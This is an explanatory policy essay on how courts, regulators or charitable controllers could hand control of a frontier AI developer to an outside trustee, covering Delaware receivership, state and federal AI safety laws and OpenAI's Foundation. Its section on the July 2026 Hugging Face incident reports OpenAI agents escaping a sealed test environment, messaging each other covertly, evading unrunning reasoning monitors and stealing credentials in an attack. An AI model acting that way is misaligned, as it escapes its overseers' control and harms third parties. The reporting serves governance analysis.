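# Transferring control of an AI developer to an outside trustee when it fails its safety duties

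## What it means to transfer control of a company

Control of a company is the power to appoint its directors and decide what it does. It usually belongs to the owners and the people they choose, but a court or government can sometimes give it to an outsider temporarily and for a limited purpose. The most familiar case is insolvency, when a company cannot pay its debts and a judge puts someone else in charge while everyone with a claim on it works out who gets what. Governments have also done this to failing banks, and occasionally to companies whose failures were not financial.

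Could an outside trustee be given control of an AI developer that breaks its safety duties, and who would have the authority to order the transfer? The question mostly concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is hardest to answer when the developer is solvent, meaning able to pay its debts, because most existing procedures for replacing a company's leadership start from unpaid debts.

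### Who decides, and who gets the money

Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, the US state where many large American companies incorporate, so this section begins with Delaware law. Shareholders own the company and elect its directors, who form the board. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* places the company's business under the board's direction unless the charter, the company's founding document, says otherwise. The board usually picks the managers, such as the chief executive, who run the company day to day.

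Shareholders who dislike the result can change the board. Under the same subchapter, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, or all of them, without giving a reason. They usually do need a reason if directors serve staggered terms. If the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only that class can vote to remove them without cause. Shareholders cannot run the company themselves. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, some major transactions require their consent, but the board makes ordinary business decisions. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, says that directors manage the investment that shareholders have at risk.

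Creditors are the people and firms the company owes money to, such as banks, bondholders, suppliers, or someone who has won a lawsuit against it. They have a right to payment but normally no vote. A regulator is a public body that enforces a particular set of laws. Courts resolve disputes among all of these parties. In Delaware, the Court of Chancery, which hears company cases, is the most important court here.

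Control rights are separate from financial claims. Suppose a company is worth 100 and has debts of 30. If a buyer paid 100 for the whole business, the creditors would collect 30 and the shareholders would keep 70. If a judge instead replaced the board with an outsider, that would change who makes the company's decisions but leave the creditors' claim at 30 and the shareholders' claim at 70.

That separation is clear on the first day but becomes less clear over time. If the outsider withdraws a dangerous product and the value of the business drops to 80, the creditors still collect 30, so the shareholders are left with 50 and bear the entire loss. Shareholders also bear any further losses until the value reaches 30, and creditors bear the losses below that. A transfer of control therefore takes no money from shareholders in itself, but it gives an outsider the power to make decisions that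 lose them money. The example also leaves out the people whom an unsafe product might hurt. They have no claim on the company's value until they can sue, which is usually after the harm.

### From a fine to nationalization

Most actions authorities can take against a company that breaks the law leave its board in place. The mildest is a fine. In the example, a fine of 5 cuts the shareholders' 70 to 65, and the same directors keep running the company. AI safety laws rely on such penalties, which a rich company can treat as a business expense.

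An order to stop an activity goes further, because it takes one decision away from the board. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reconstructs a version of this that occurred in the United States in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic publicly released its model Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from it and from a related restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It publicly contested the directive, trained a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had alarmed the government, and restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

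Anthropic's leadership continued to run the company throughout those weeks. The government settled one question, and the company chose how to comply and what to fix. The government also had no law designed for this purpose. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding stopping requirements in only seven, and none fully specified when a system may restart. Anthropic wants Congress to fill part of this gap by giving the government legal authority to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026).

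A stop order works best against a hazard that the authority can identify. If the problem is how a company makes decisions, stopping one model does little, because the same people will decide about the next one.

A monitor is an outsider who inspects and reports but cannot run the company. The nearest thing in American AI policy is the voluntary accord that the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed with President Trump in September 2026. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), its main measures include having internal and external auditors assess safety. A monitor takes less away from the board than a stop order does, because the board keeps every decision. But monitoring is more intrusive in that it lasts and lets an outsider learn what is going on inside the company. A monitor's findings are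 useful only to the extent that whoever reads them has the power to act on them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, also told AP that oversight gets harder as the models get more powerful.

The next arrangement is the outside trustee, a person from outside the company who takes over powers of its board or owners for a limited purpose. Unlike the earlier arrangements, this one can let an outsider do the board's whole job, including deciding what to build, what to release and whom to hire. The shareholders still own the company and expect to regain control, or at least to be paid.

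A forced sale permanently changes who owns the company. The former owners receive the sale price, and the buyer appoints a new board. Whether this improves safety depends on the buyer, and very few buyers could afford a frontier developer at present prices.

Nationalization makes the state a company's owner, with the right to appoint whoever runs it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says a direct takeover of an American lab would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that would be hard to settle quickly. It predicts that Washington will instead advance in stages. The government would first gain visibility into the labs through reporting and testing, then a say over training runs and releases, and then integrate the labs closely with defense and intelligence work. Outright seizure would become a serious option only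 if all those steps failed, or after a crisis. This path doesn't include a temporary transfer of control, so the government would go from influencing a company to owning it with no reversible step in between.

Partial public ownership is also under discussion. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that Trump was open to the government owning part of these companies. Such a stake would certainly transfer money, but it would transfer control only if the shares carried enough votes.

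One proposal does not fit on this ladder because it could shut a company down rather than change who runs it. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* set out a bill that would prohibit AI systems matching or exceeding human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorization to operate and forfeit associated assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, which reported that the bill was still in committee in November. The press has called this a corporate death penalty, though Sanders's office did not explain to The Daily Wire how it would work or whether anyone would liquidate the company's assets. After a shutdown, the company's models, computers and obligations to customers would still exist, and somebody would have to take charge of them.

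### The kinds of outside officer

Outside trustee is a general term. Statutes use several narrower ones, and the names overlap from country to country.

| Officer | Who makes the appointment | The task |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | A court or a regulator | Run the company or wind it up |
| Custodian | A court | In Delaware, keep a business going; elsewhere, sometimes hold its shares |
| Conservator | Usually a regulator | Preserve an institution, typically a financial one, and restore it to health |
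| Bankruptcy trustee | An official or the creditors, under a court's supervision | Replace the management of a bankrupt company |
| Commissioner | A government | Run a company under a special statute |
| Monitor | A court or regulator, or the company itself under a settlement | Inspect and report, with no power to run anything |

Apart from the monitor, these officers can have very wide powers. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XI. Insolvency; Receivers and Trustees*, a receiver takes charge of the company's assets and affairs and may do anything necessary that the company could have done. Title to the company's property passes to the receiver automatically, except for land outside the state. When a bankruptcy trustee carries out a federal bankruptcy court's orders, the same subchapter treats the trustee's acts as though every director and shareholder had agreed to them. Those acts can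 include replacing the board, rewriting the charter and issuing new shares. Staff can still resign, however, and researchers are much of what there is to control in an AI company.

A judge can appoint a receiver only if the company is insolvent, and even then may refuse. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver*, a law firm's note on a 2022 refusal, adds that the court looks for special circumstances in which a receiver would be useful.

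Custodians are more relevant here because Delaware does not require a company to be insolvent before a court appoints one. Any shareholder may ask the Court of Chancery for a custodian when the shareholders are too divided to elect directors, or when the directors are so divided that the business faces irreparable injury and the shareholders can't break the tie (Counsel Stack, *Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock*). A custodian has all the powers of a receiver but must normally continue the business rather than liquidate it, unless the court orders otherwise (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226*).

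In 2015 the court used this power on TransPerfect, a translation business whose two founders could no longer agree on how to run it. The judge ordered the company's sale even though it was solvent and quite profitable, according to Delaware Business Court Insider's *Chancery Orders Sale of Solvent Company to Resolve Board Deadlock* (2015).

So an outsider can sometimes take over a solvent company, even in a state whose law defers heavily to directors. But the precedent is narrow. The trigger was a quarrel inside the company, and the remedy existed to protect the owners from each other. A regulator cannot apply under this section, and an AI developer whose directors agreed unanimously to ignore a safety duty would not be deadlocked.

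### Five questions to put to every case

The cases that bear on AI developers come from bankruptcy, banking, electricity, steel and semiconductors, and they have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable:

1. What event or finding allows control to pass, and who has to establish it?
2. What can the outsider do once in charge?
3. What do the shareholders and creditors keep?
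4. Who can propose the plan that settles claims, ownership and future conduct, and does that person have a reason to propose one that works?
5. How does control return, and to whom?

Under Delaware's ordinary receivership, any creditor or shareholder of an insolvent company can ask a court to appoint a receiver, whose powers last as long as the court thinks necessary. Creditors must prove their claims under oath by a deadline or risk getting nothing. The receiver is paid from the company's assets before any distribution, and shareholders get anything left after creditors are paid.

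The receivership rules provide little detail on the fourth question. They contain no general procedure for proposing a reorganization, although the court can enforce a compromise with creditors or shareholders where the company's charter provides for one. The rules are clearer on the fifth question. If the reason for liquidating the company disappears, the court may end the proceedings and direct the receiver to return the remaining property.

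The last two questions matter at least as much as the first but get less attention. Removing a board takes one court order, but someone then has to work out what a safe version of the company looks like, persuade a judge or regulator to accept it, and find people fit to run it. If nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to do that, the outsider stays indefinitely or the old board comes back unchanged.

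### Why a valuable company is the hard case

Insolvency law can transfer control of a company because the owners' money is gone. If the value of the earlier company, with its debts of 30, falls to 20, the shares are worth nothing and the creditors are 10 short, so the creditors bear the loss from every further mistake. Taking control from the board that the shareholders elected is then easy to defend, because the shareholders have nothing left in the company to protect.

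An unsafe AI developer may be in the opposite position. On November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced its first public sale of stock, 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion. That figure includes stock options and restricted stock; without them, the valuation was about $1.1 trillion, according to *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Both figures correspond to the 70 in the example, not the 100, because a share price measures what investors expect to be left for them after creditors are paid.

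Investors do change their minds about such numbers. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers' estimates fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after a market fall on November 5, though even the lower figures were enormous. Anthropic was also unlikely to become insolvent in the other common sense, which is running out of cash to pay its bills. It had spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, and the share sale and a private placement together came to $107.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times.

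The creditors of a company like that are safe, so they have no reason to ask for a receiver. The shareholders have strong reason to oppose one because they have a lot to lose. Members of the public have the most at stake in the developer's safety, but they usually hold neither its debt nor its shares. A disaster could produce claims large enough to bankrupt the developer, and insolvency law would then apply, but only after the harm.

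If a member of the public bought one Anthropic share and asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver because the company had broken a safety law, the application would fail the first condition, insolvency, because the company is solvent. The authority to replace a solvent developer's leadership has to come from another source, and the first place to look is the statutes that create the safety duties.

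## What AI safety laws allow when a developer breaks its duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the earliest of the American statutes. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts most of its duties on those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These larger companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, because a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped its developer's control.

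The company must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about its risks. If it breaks any of these duties, or departs from its own framework, only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

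Under SB 53, the state enforces a framework that the company writes. The company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a developer that wants to drop an expensive safeguard can stay within the law by amending the framework first. SB 53 is therefore a poor basis for triggering anything as drastic as a change of control, because the most serious breach under it may be a broken promise that a more careful company would never have made.

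SB 53 provides for injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, only when an employee responsible for safety risks suffers retaliation for reporting a danger. The employee can ask a court for one, and an appeal doesn't suspend it. The statute gives the attorney general no matching power to stop the reported danger. Anonymous reports made through the company's internal channel go to its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing, and the law relies on the board to fix the problems it hears about.

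### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in early 2026, closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) imposes the same central duty to publish and follow a framework, uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services collects the reports and can write further rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's regulators lack this rulemaking authority. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

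Those figures are a tenth of what the legislature first proposed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* puts the original maximums at $10 million and $30 million. A comment in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the new penalties "modest" and reported that the governor had brought them down. The amendment passed the state senate by 58 votes to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), which suggests there was little support for restoring the original maximums.

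Under the New York law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and contact people. Although this requirement resembles a license, the state cannot refuse or revoke the statement for unsafe conduct. A company that operates without a statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

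Illinois has adopted the third state law, SB 315. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats all three as variations on a common set of requirements and recommends that Congress build a national law on them.

The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines and gives regulators broader powers. Under Article 55, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Article 93 also lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the same board still decides what the company builds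 afterwards.

### The federal bill and the company blueprints

No federal frontier AI law is in force, but Representative Jay Obernolte's bill of July 2026 is detailed enough to compare with the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for company frameworks. It would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would have access to records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

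The verifier is a monitor in the sense used earlier. It can recommend corrective actions, and the company then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. Lying in that description would be a violation. The bill's own list of penalties does not cover declining to follow the recommendations, but the bill leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted into the scheme, could seek an injunction and up to $1 million per violation per day for violations of the reporting and verification duties.

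The strongest powers belong to the Secretary of Commerce. If a verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, in these steps:

1. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it on the company, which normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. It lasts at most 45 days.
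2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing adequate evidence.
3. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but needs a new finding based on current facts each time.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Constitutional claims can go to court earlier.

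Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, which would fill the gap Perez found in existing stopping rules. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who willfully violated one, or directed someone else to, could face up to ten years in prison.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes letting senior officials immediately halt dangerous development or recall a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also proposes penalties, without specifying amounts, and a standing team of government examiners modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision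 of the largest banks. The proposal does not include bank regulators' power to take over a failing institution.

OpenAI's blueprint asks for less, calling for "enforceable consequences" without naming any. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. If the evaluation ran late, the developer could release the model without penalty. Anthropic has gone further by supporting a government power to block or delay dangerous deployments.

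| Law or proposal | Who enforces it | Heaviest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $3 million per repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce; US and opted-in state attorneys general | Suspension of the model; $10 million per violation per day; ten years in prison |
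| ARI blueprint | Federal regulator and courts | Halt or recall of the model; penalties without amounts |
| OpenAI blueprint | Not specified | "Enforceable consequences" |

The power to remove a director or appoint an outside trustee does not appear in SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the FRONTIER Act, ARI's blueprint or OpenAI's recommendations on legislation and federal institutions. ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its framework, and the FRONTIER Act would have auditors examine whether senior safety staff have real authority, but the company would choose the officer and the staff and could replace them. Prison terms come closest to affecting who runs the company, because a convicted chief executive would probably lose the job, but the board would pick the successor.

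### What the June 2026 directive left alone

The Commerce Department's directive against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, described earlier, was a remedy of this kind. It restricted two products but gave no official a seat on Anthropic's board or a vote on its next model.

The government depended on Anthropic's leaders to supply the fix. These leaders had a reason to hurry, because they could not sell the product in the meantime. The arrangement would have worked much less well if they had been hiding risks or ignoring their own safety staff.

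The directive also left the company unsure of the rules. ARI complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing model releases on unspecified criteria. The House bill would replace such ad hoc restrictions with emergency orders, which would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could still apply to a category of people, such as foreign nationals. Under the bill, Anthropic would have received written reasons and conditions for lifting the order, but not necessarily a faster outcome. The bill allows up to 40 days for requesting and deciding a hearing, which is longer than the whole June episode lasted.

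The exclusivity clause was written to limit the government's power over products, but it might also make it harder to put an outside trustee in charge of a developer. If the Justice Department asked a judge to appoint a trustee who could stop a dangerous model, the company could argue that the government was trying to restrict the model on grounds that Congress had reserved for emergency orders.

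### Why a fine may not change the decision

A fine can fail to deter a developer because it is too small. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties are larger. Violating a single emergency order for a year could cost $3.65 billion, about 3.4 percent of the $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November 2026. A company might still pay that if it thought it would lose the market to a competitor by obeying the order.

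Legislators could raise the penalties, as the EU has, but a company still cannot lose more than it owns, and its shareholders normally cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Take the company from the earlier example, which is worth 100 and owes 30, leaving its shareholders with 70. Suppose it can spend 2 on a safeguard that removes a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing other people 1,000. The safeguard prevents an expected harm of 10, so it is well worth buying for society as a whole. But the shareholders' own expected loss is only 1 percent of 70, or 0.7, so they are better off without the safeguard, even if the courts would award the victims full damages.

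A fine for skipping the safeguard can correct this before any disaster happens, provided the authorities notice. If they always caught the company, a fine of a little over 1.3 would make the safeguard cheaper than skipping it. If they caught it one time in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed 130, which is more than the shareholders have. So large fines work best with inspection, and they stop working where violations are hard to detect. Judging whether a company has tested a model properly is harder than checking whether it filed a report on time, which is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act's verifiers and ARI's examiners.

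This limit affects some developers more than others. Anthropic's shares were worth over $1 trillion at its public offering, so it could in principle pay many times over for a $1 billion accident, the threshold in the American definitions of catastrophe. Such a company would struggle to pay only if a disaster were on the scale of a pandemic or wiped out most of its share price. A developer that only just meets the state laws' revenue threshold would struggle to pay for a much smaller disaster.

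Fines also fall on shareholders rather than on the managers who decide whether to comply. A chief executive who expects to leave within three years, or who sincerely believes that the company must reach some capability first, may not consider the penalty. Prison terms punish managers directly, but only after a prosecutor proves they acted willfully. Neither fines nor prison terms give the company better managers while the danger continues.

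### From an injunction to a receiver

Courts can act against a defendant who keeps breaking the law even if no AI statute mentions trustees. A judge first issues an injunction telling the defendant what to do. If the defendant disobeys, the judge can find it in contempt of court and impose sanctions to force compliance. A federal judge can order a fine that grows each day until the defendant obeys, and no statute caps the total as SB 53 caps its penalties. If sanctions fail, the judge may appoint a receiver to carry out the order in the defendant's place. The judge can do this because the defendant disobeyed the court, regardless of its finances.

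The FRONTIER Act would let federal and state attorneys general ask for an injunction. In a case about an emergency order, the judge would have to issue "an injunction, restraining order, or other order requiring compliance" once the government proved a violation. The government could argue that a receivership is such an order, but a court might well expect clearer authorization from Congress before transferring control of a trillion-dollar company.

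California's attorney general can already seek a receiver under a law other than SB 53, the state's AI statute. The Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general sue over any unlawful business practice, and violations of other statutes generally count as unlawful. Section 17203 of that law allows courts to issue injunctions and expressly allows them to appoint a receiver to stop the practice. The Legislature also provided that SB 53's duties do not limit remedies under existing law. The attorney general could therefore argue that a developer's repeated violations of SB 53 justify a receiver even if the developer is solvent.

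The argument has obvious weaknesses. A judge would see that legislators had considered a $10 million penalty, settled on $1 million, and given the attorney general no power to seek an injunction over the safety duties. Appointing someone to run the company over a misleading safety report would look far out of proportion. The argument would be stronger if the company had ignored several court orders, and stronger still if somebody had already been hurt. It would lose its legal basis if the FRONTIER Act passed, because that House bill would stop states from enforcing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties against developers.

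New York has a comparable general law. Section 63(12) of its Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. In 2022, a judge in such a case placed an independent monitor over the Trump Organization, a private company that was paying its debts. The RAISE Act likewise leaves other legal remedies intact. States have also applied general laws to AI companies, in suits against the chatbot company Character.AI and in two attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI.

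### The Rikers Island remediation manager

The clearest recent example of the last step, in which a court moves from finding contempt to putting an outsider in charge, is Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex. In 2015 the city settled a lawsuit over violence by staff there. The settlement became a court order, and a monitor reported on the city's progress for the next nine years, but violence stayed high. In November 2024 the federal judge, Laura Taylor Swain, held the city in contempt of 18 provisions of her court's orders. She found that the provisions were clear, the evidence of violations was clear and convincing, and the city had not made a reasonably diligent effort to comply.

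Contempt alone did not entitle the people held at Rikers to a receiver. Swain used a test that federal courts have developed in cases about prisons, schools and other public institutions, which looks at:

- whether there is a grave and immediate threat of harm, or harm already happening;
- whether milder measures have failed or would be futile;
- whether insisting on compliance would only lead to more confrontation and delay;
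- whether the existing leadership can turn things around in a reasonable time;
- whether the defendant has acted in bad faith;
- whether it is wasting resources;
- whether a receiver could provide a reasonably quick and efficient remedy.

Courts give the first two the most weight. A federal statute on prison lawsuits also required Swain to choose a remedy that was narrow, necessary and no more intrusive than the problem required. That statute would not apply to an AI developer, but a judge would probably want to show similar restraint before displacing a private board.

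In May 2025 Swain ordered the appointment of a "remediation manager", who is effectively a receiver. The manager answers to the court and can use the powers of the city's correction commissioner as far as necessary to cure the contempt. The manager can change policies, hire, promote, discipline and reassign staff, and ask the court to set aside laws or contracts that prevent the contempt from being cured. The commissioner keeps the rest of the job. The city had suggested making its own commissioner compliance director as well, but Swain wanted someone independent of the city.

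A court could split control of an AI company in the same way, putting an outsider in charge of testing, security and release decisions and leaving sales, finance and most research with the existing managers. The division would be messy, because delaying a release affects everyone's budget, and safety work uses the same researchers and computers as product work. Still, it would take much less from the owners than replacing the whole board.

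Rikers is a less encouraging example on speed. Almost ten years passed between the settlement and the order for a manager, while the monitor repeatedly documented the failures. A judge dealing with an AI developer could move faster if the danger were plain, but the test calls for evidence that milder measures have failed, and a court has to spend time trying them to get it. The first requirement would also be hard to meet, because the worst harm from an AI model may be one that has never happened, whereas the violence at Rikers was visible in injury counts.

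The biggest difference is that Rikers is a public body. It has no shareholders, and nobody can sell it or compete with it. When the manager spends more on staff, the city's taxpayers pay. Federal courts do appoint receivers over private companies, most often when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, accuses managers of defrauding investors. Those receivers recover money for the investors. A receiver who kept a profitable model off the market to protect the public would cost the shareholders money, so they would have good reason to fight the appointment.

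## Outside control already built into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are each already partly controlled by a body that is supposed to put the public first, a charity at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. A court that appoints a receiver has to take control from people who will fight to keep it, but these bodies can already choose and remove company directors without waiting for a court order, a broken law or an unpaid debt.

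### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In late 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in October 2025 they accepted a compromise. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

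The two attorneys general secured 20 concessions in return for not objecting. The main ones appear in the agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider investors' financial interests.
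- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers. At least one other Foundation director must also stay off that board.
- The company supplies the Foundation with staff and resources for free. If they disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.
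- The Foundation gives California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to weaker rights for its Class N shares.

The rule about safety decisions goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law, under which directors balance the public purpose against profit. The other protections have gaps. The notice requirement gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto, and the Foundation's board can give up all its Class N shares. Disputes under the California agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, but the agreement sets no penalty for a breach.

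Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and advocates who had opposed OpenAI's original plan. The Foundation started with about 26 percent of the shares. If votes follow shares, the other investors would need about 90 percent of their own votes to reach two-thirds without the Foundation. The Foundation would then pick the replacements, so shareholders could more easily use this power to intimidate a director than to take over the company.

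A bigger weakness is that the two boards are mostly the same people, who would have to supervise themselves. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second director who is not on the company's board.

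When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 is some evidence against that. He said that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. He did not publicly explain which risks had prompted the delays, so it's hard to tell whether the committee had stopped anything the company badly wanted to release.

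### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) used reports by OpenAI, outside investigators and the press to reconstruct the events, which it compared with the concessions.

The trouble started two months earlier, when agents in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. By May 12 they were leaving each other messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed but did not understand what it meant. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it, unintentionally wiping the message board, and resumed cyber evaluations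 on July 7.

The agents soon found another way to communicate. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted a weekend and involved more than 17,000 actions. They stole internal credentials, copied private code, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had published an account of the attack and gone to the police.

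Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was probably foreseeable and avoidable. It rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission should count in safety decisions. It gives the same rating on resources for the Foundation because it found no sign of staff dedicated to helping the safety committee's part-time members. These are a critic's judgments, based on public information. Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes, which matters most for judging the structure. If the committee knew and did nothing, it failed in its duty, but if nobody told it, its power to halt a release was useless because it had no reason to act.

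The incident also happened before any release. The agreement gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment" and an approval right over safety-related actions. These rights could well cover internal testing, but the documents that define them are not public. The only power that both attorneys general spelled out is halting a release, which would be too late if a model did damage during a test.

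OpenAI's written safety policies have the same problem. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain describes this framework as narrower than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The older framework covers models used inside the company, while the newer one mostly covers models released to others. OpenAI therefore faces SB 53's penalties for breaking the newer framework, which is less relevant to the kind of failure that occurred.

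OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments, and assigned the safety committee to oversee the investigation. On November 16, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. As monitors, they may provide some of the information the committee lacks, but they don't add to its powers.

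Three safety employees dismissed by OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, have also taken a complaint to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told it and two other oversight bodies that their firing had made colleagues afraid to speak openly. This is their side of the dispute, but if they are right, the committee is losing the people most likely to tell it what is going wrong.

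### What an attorney general could ask a court to do

A charity has no owners who can sue its directors for neglecting their duties, so state law gives that job to the attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could therefore intervene if the Foundation's directors kept company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

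A court could indirectly change who controls a developer, even a solvent one, by removing directors of the charitable Foundation who had breached their duties. Their successors could then use the Class N shares to replace the company's board. The company's shareholders would keep all of their shares.

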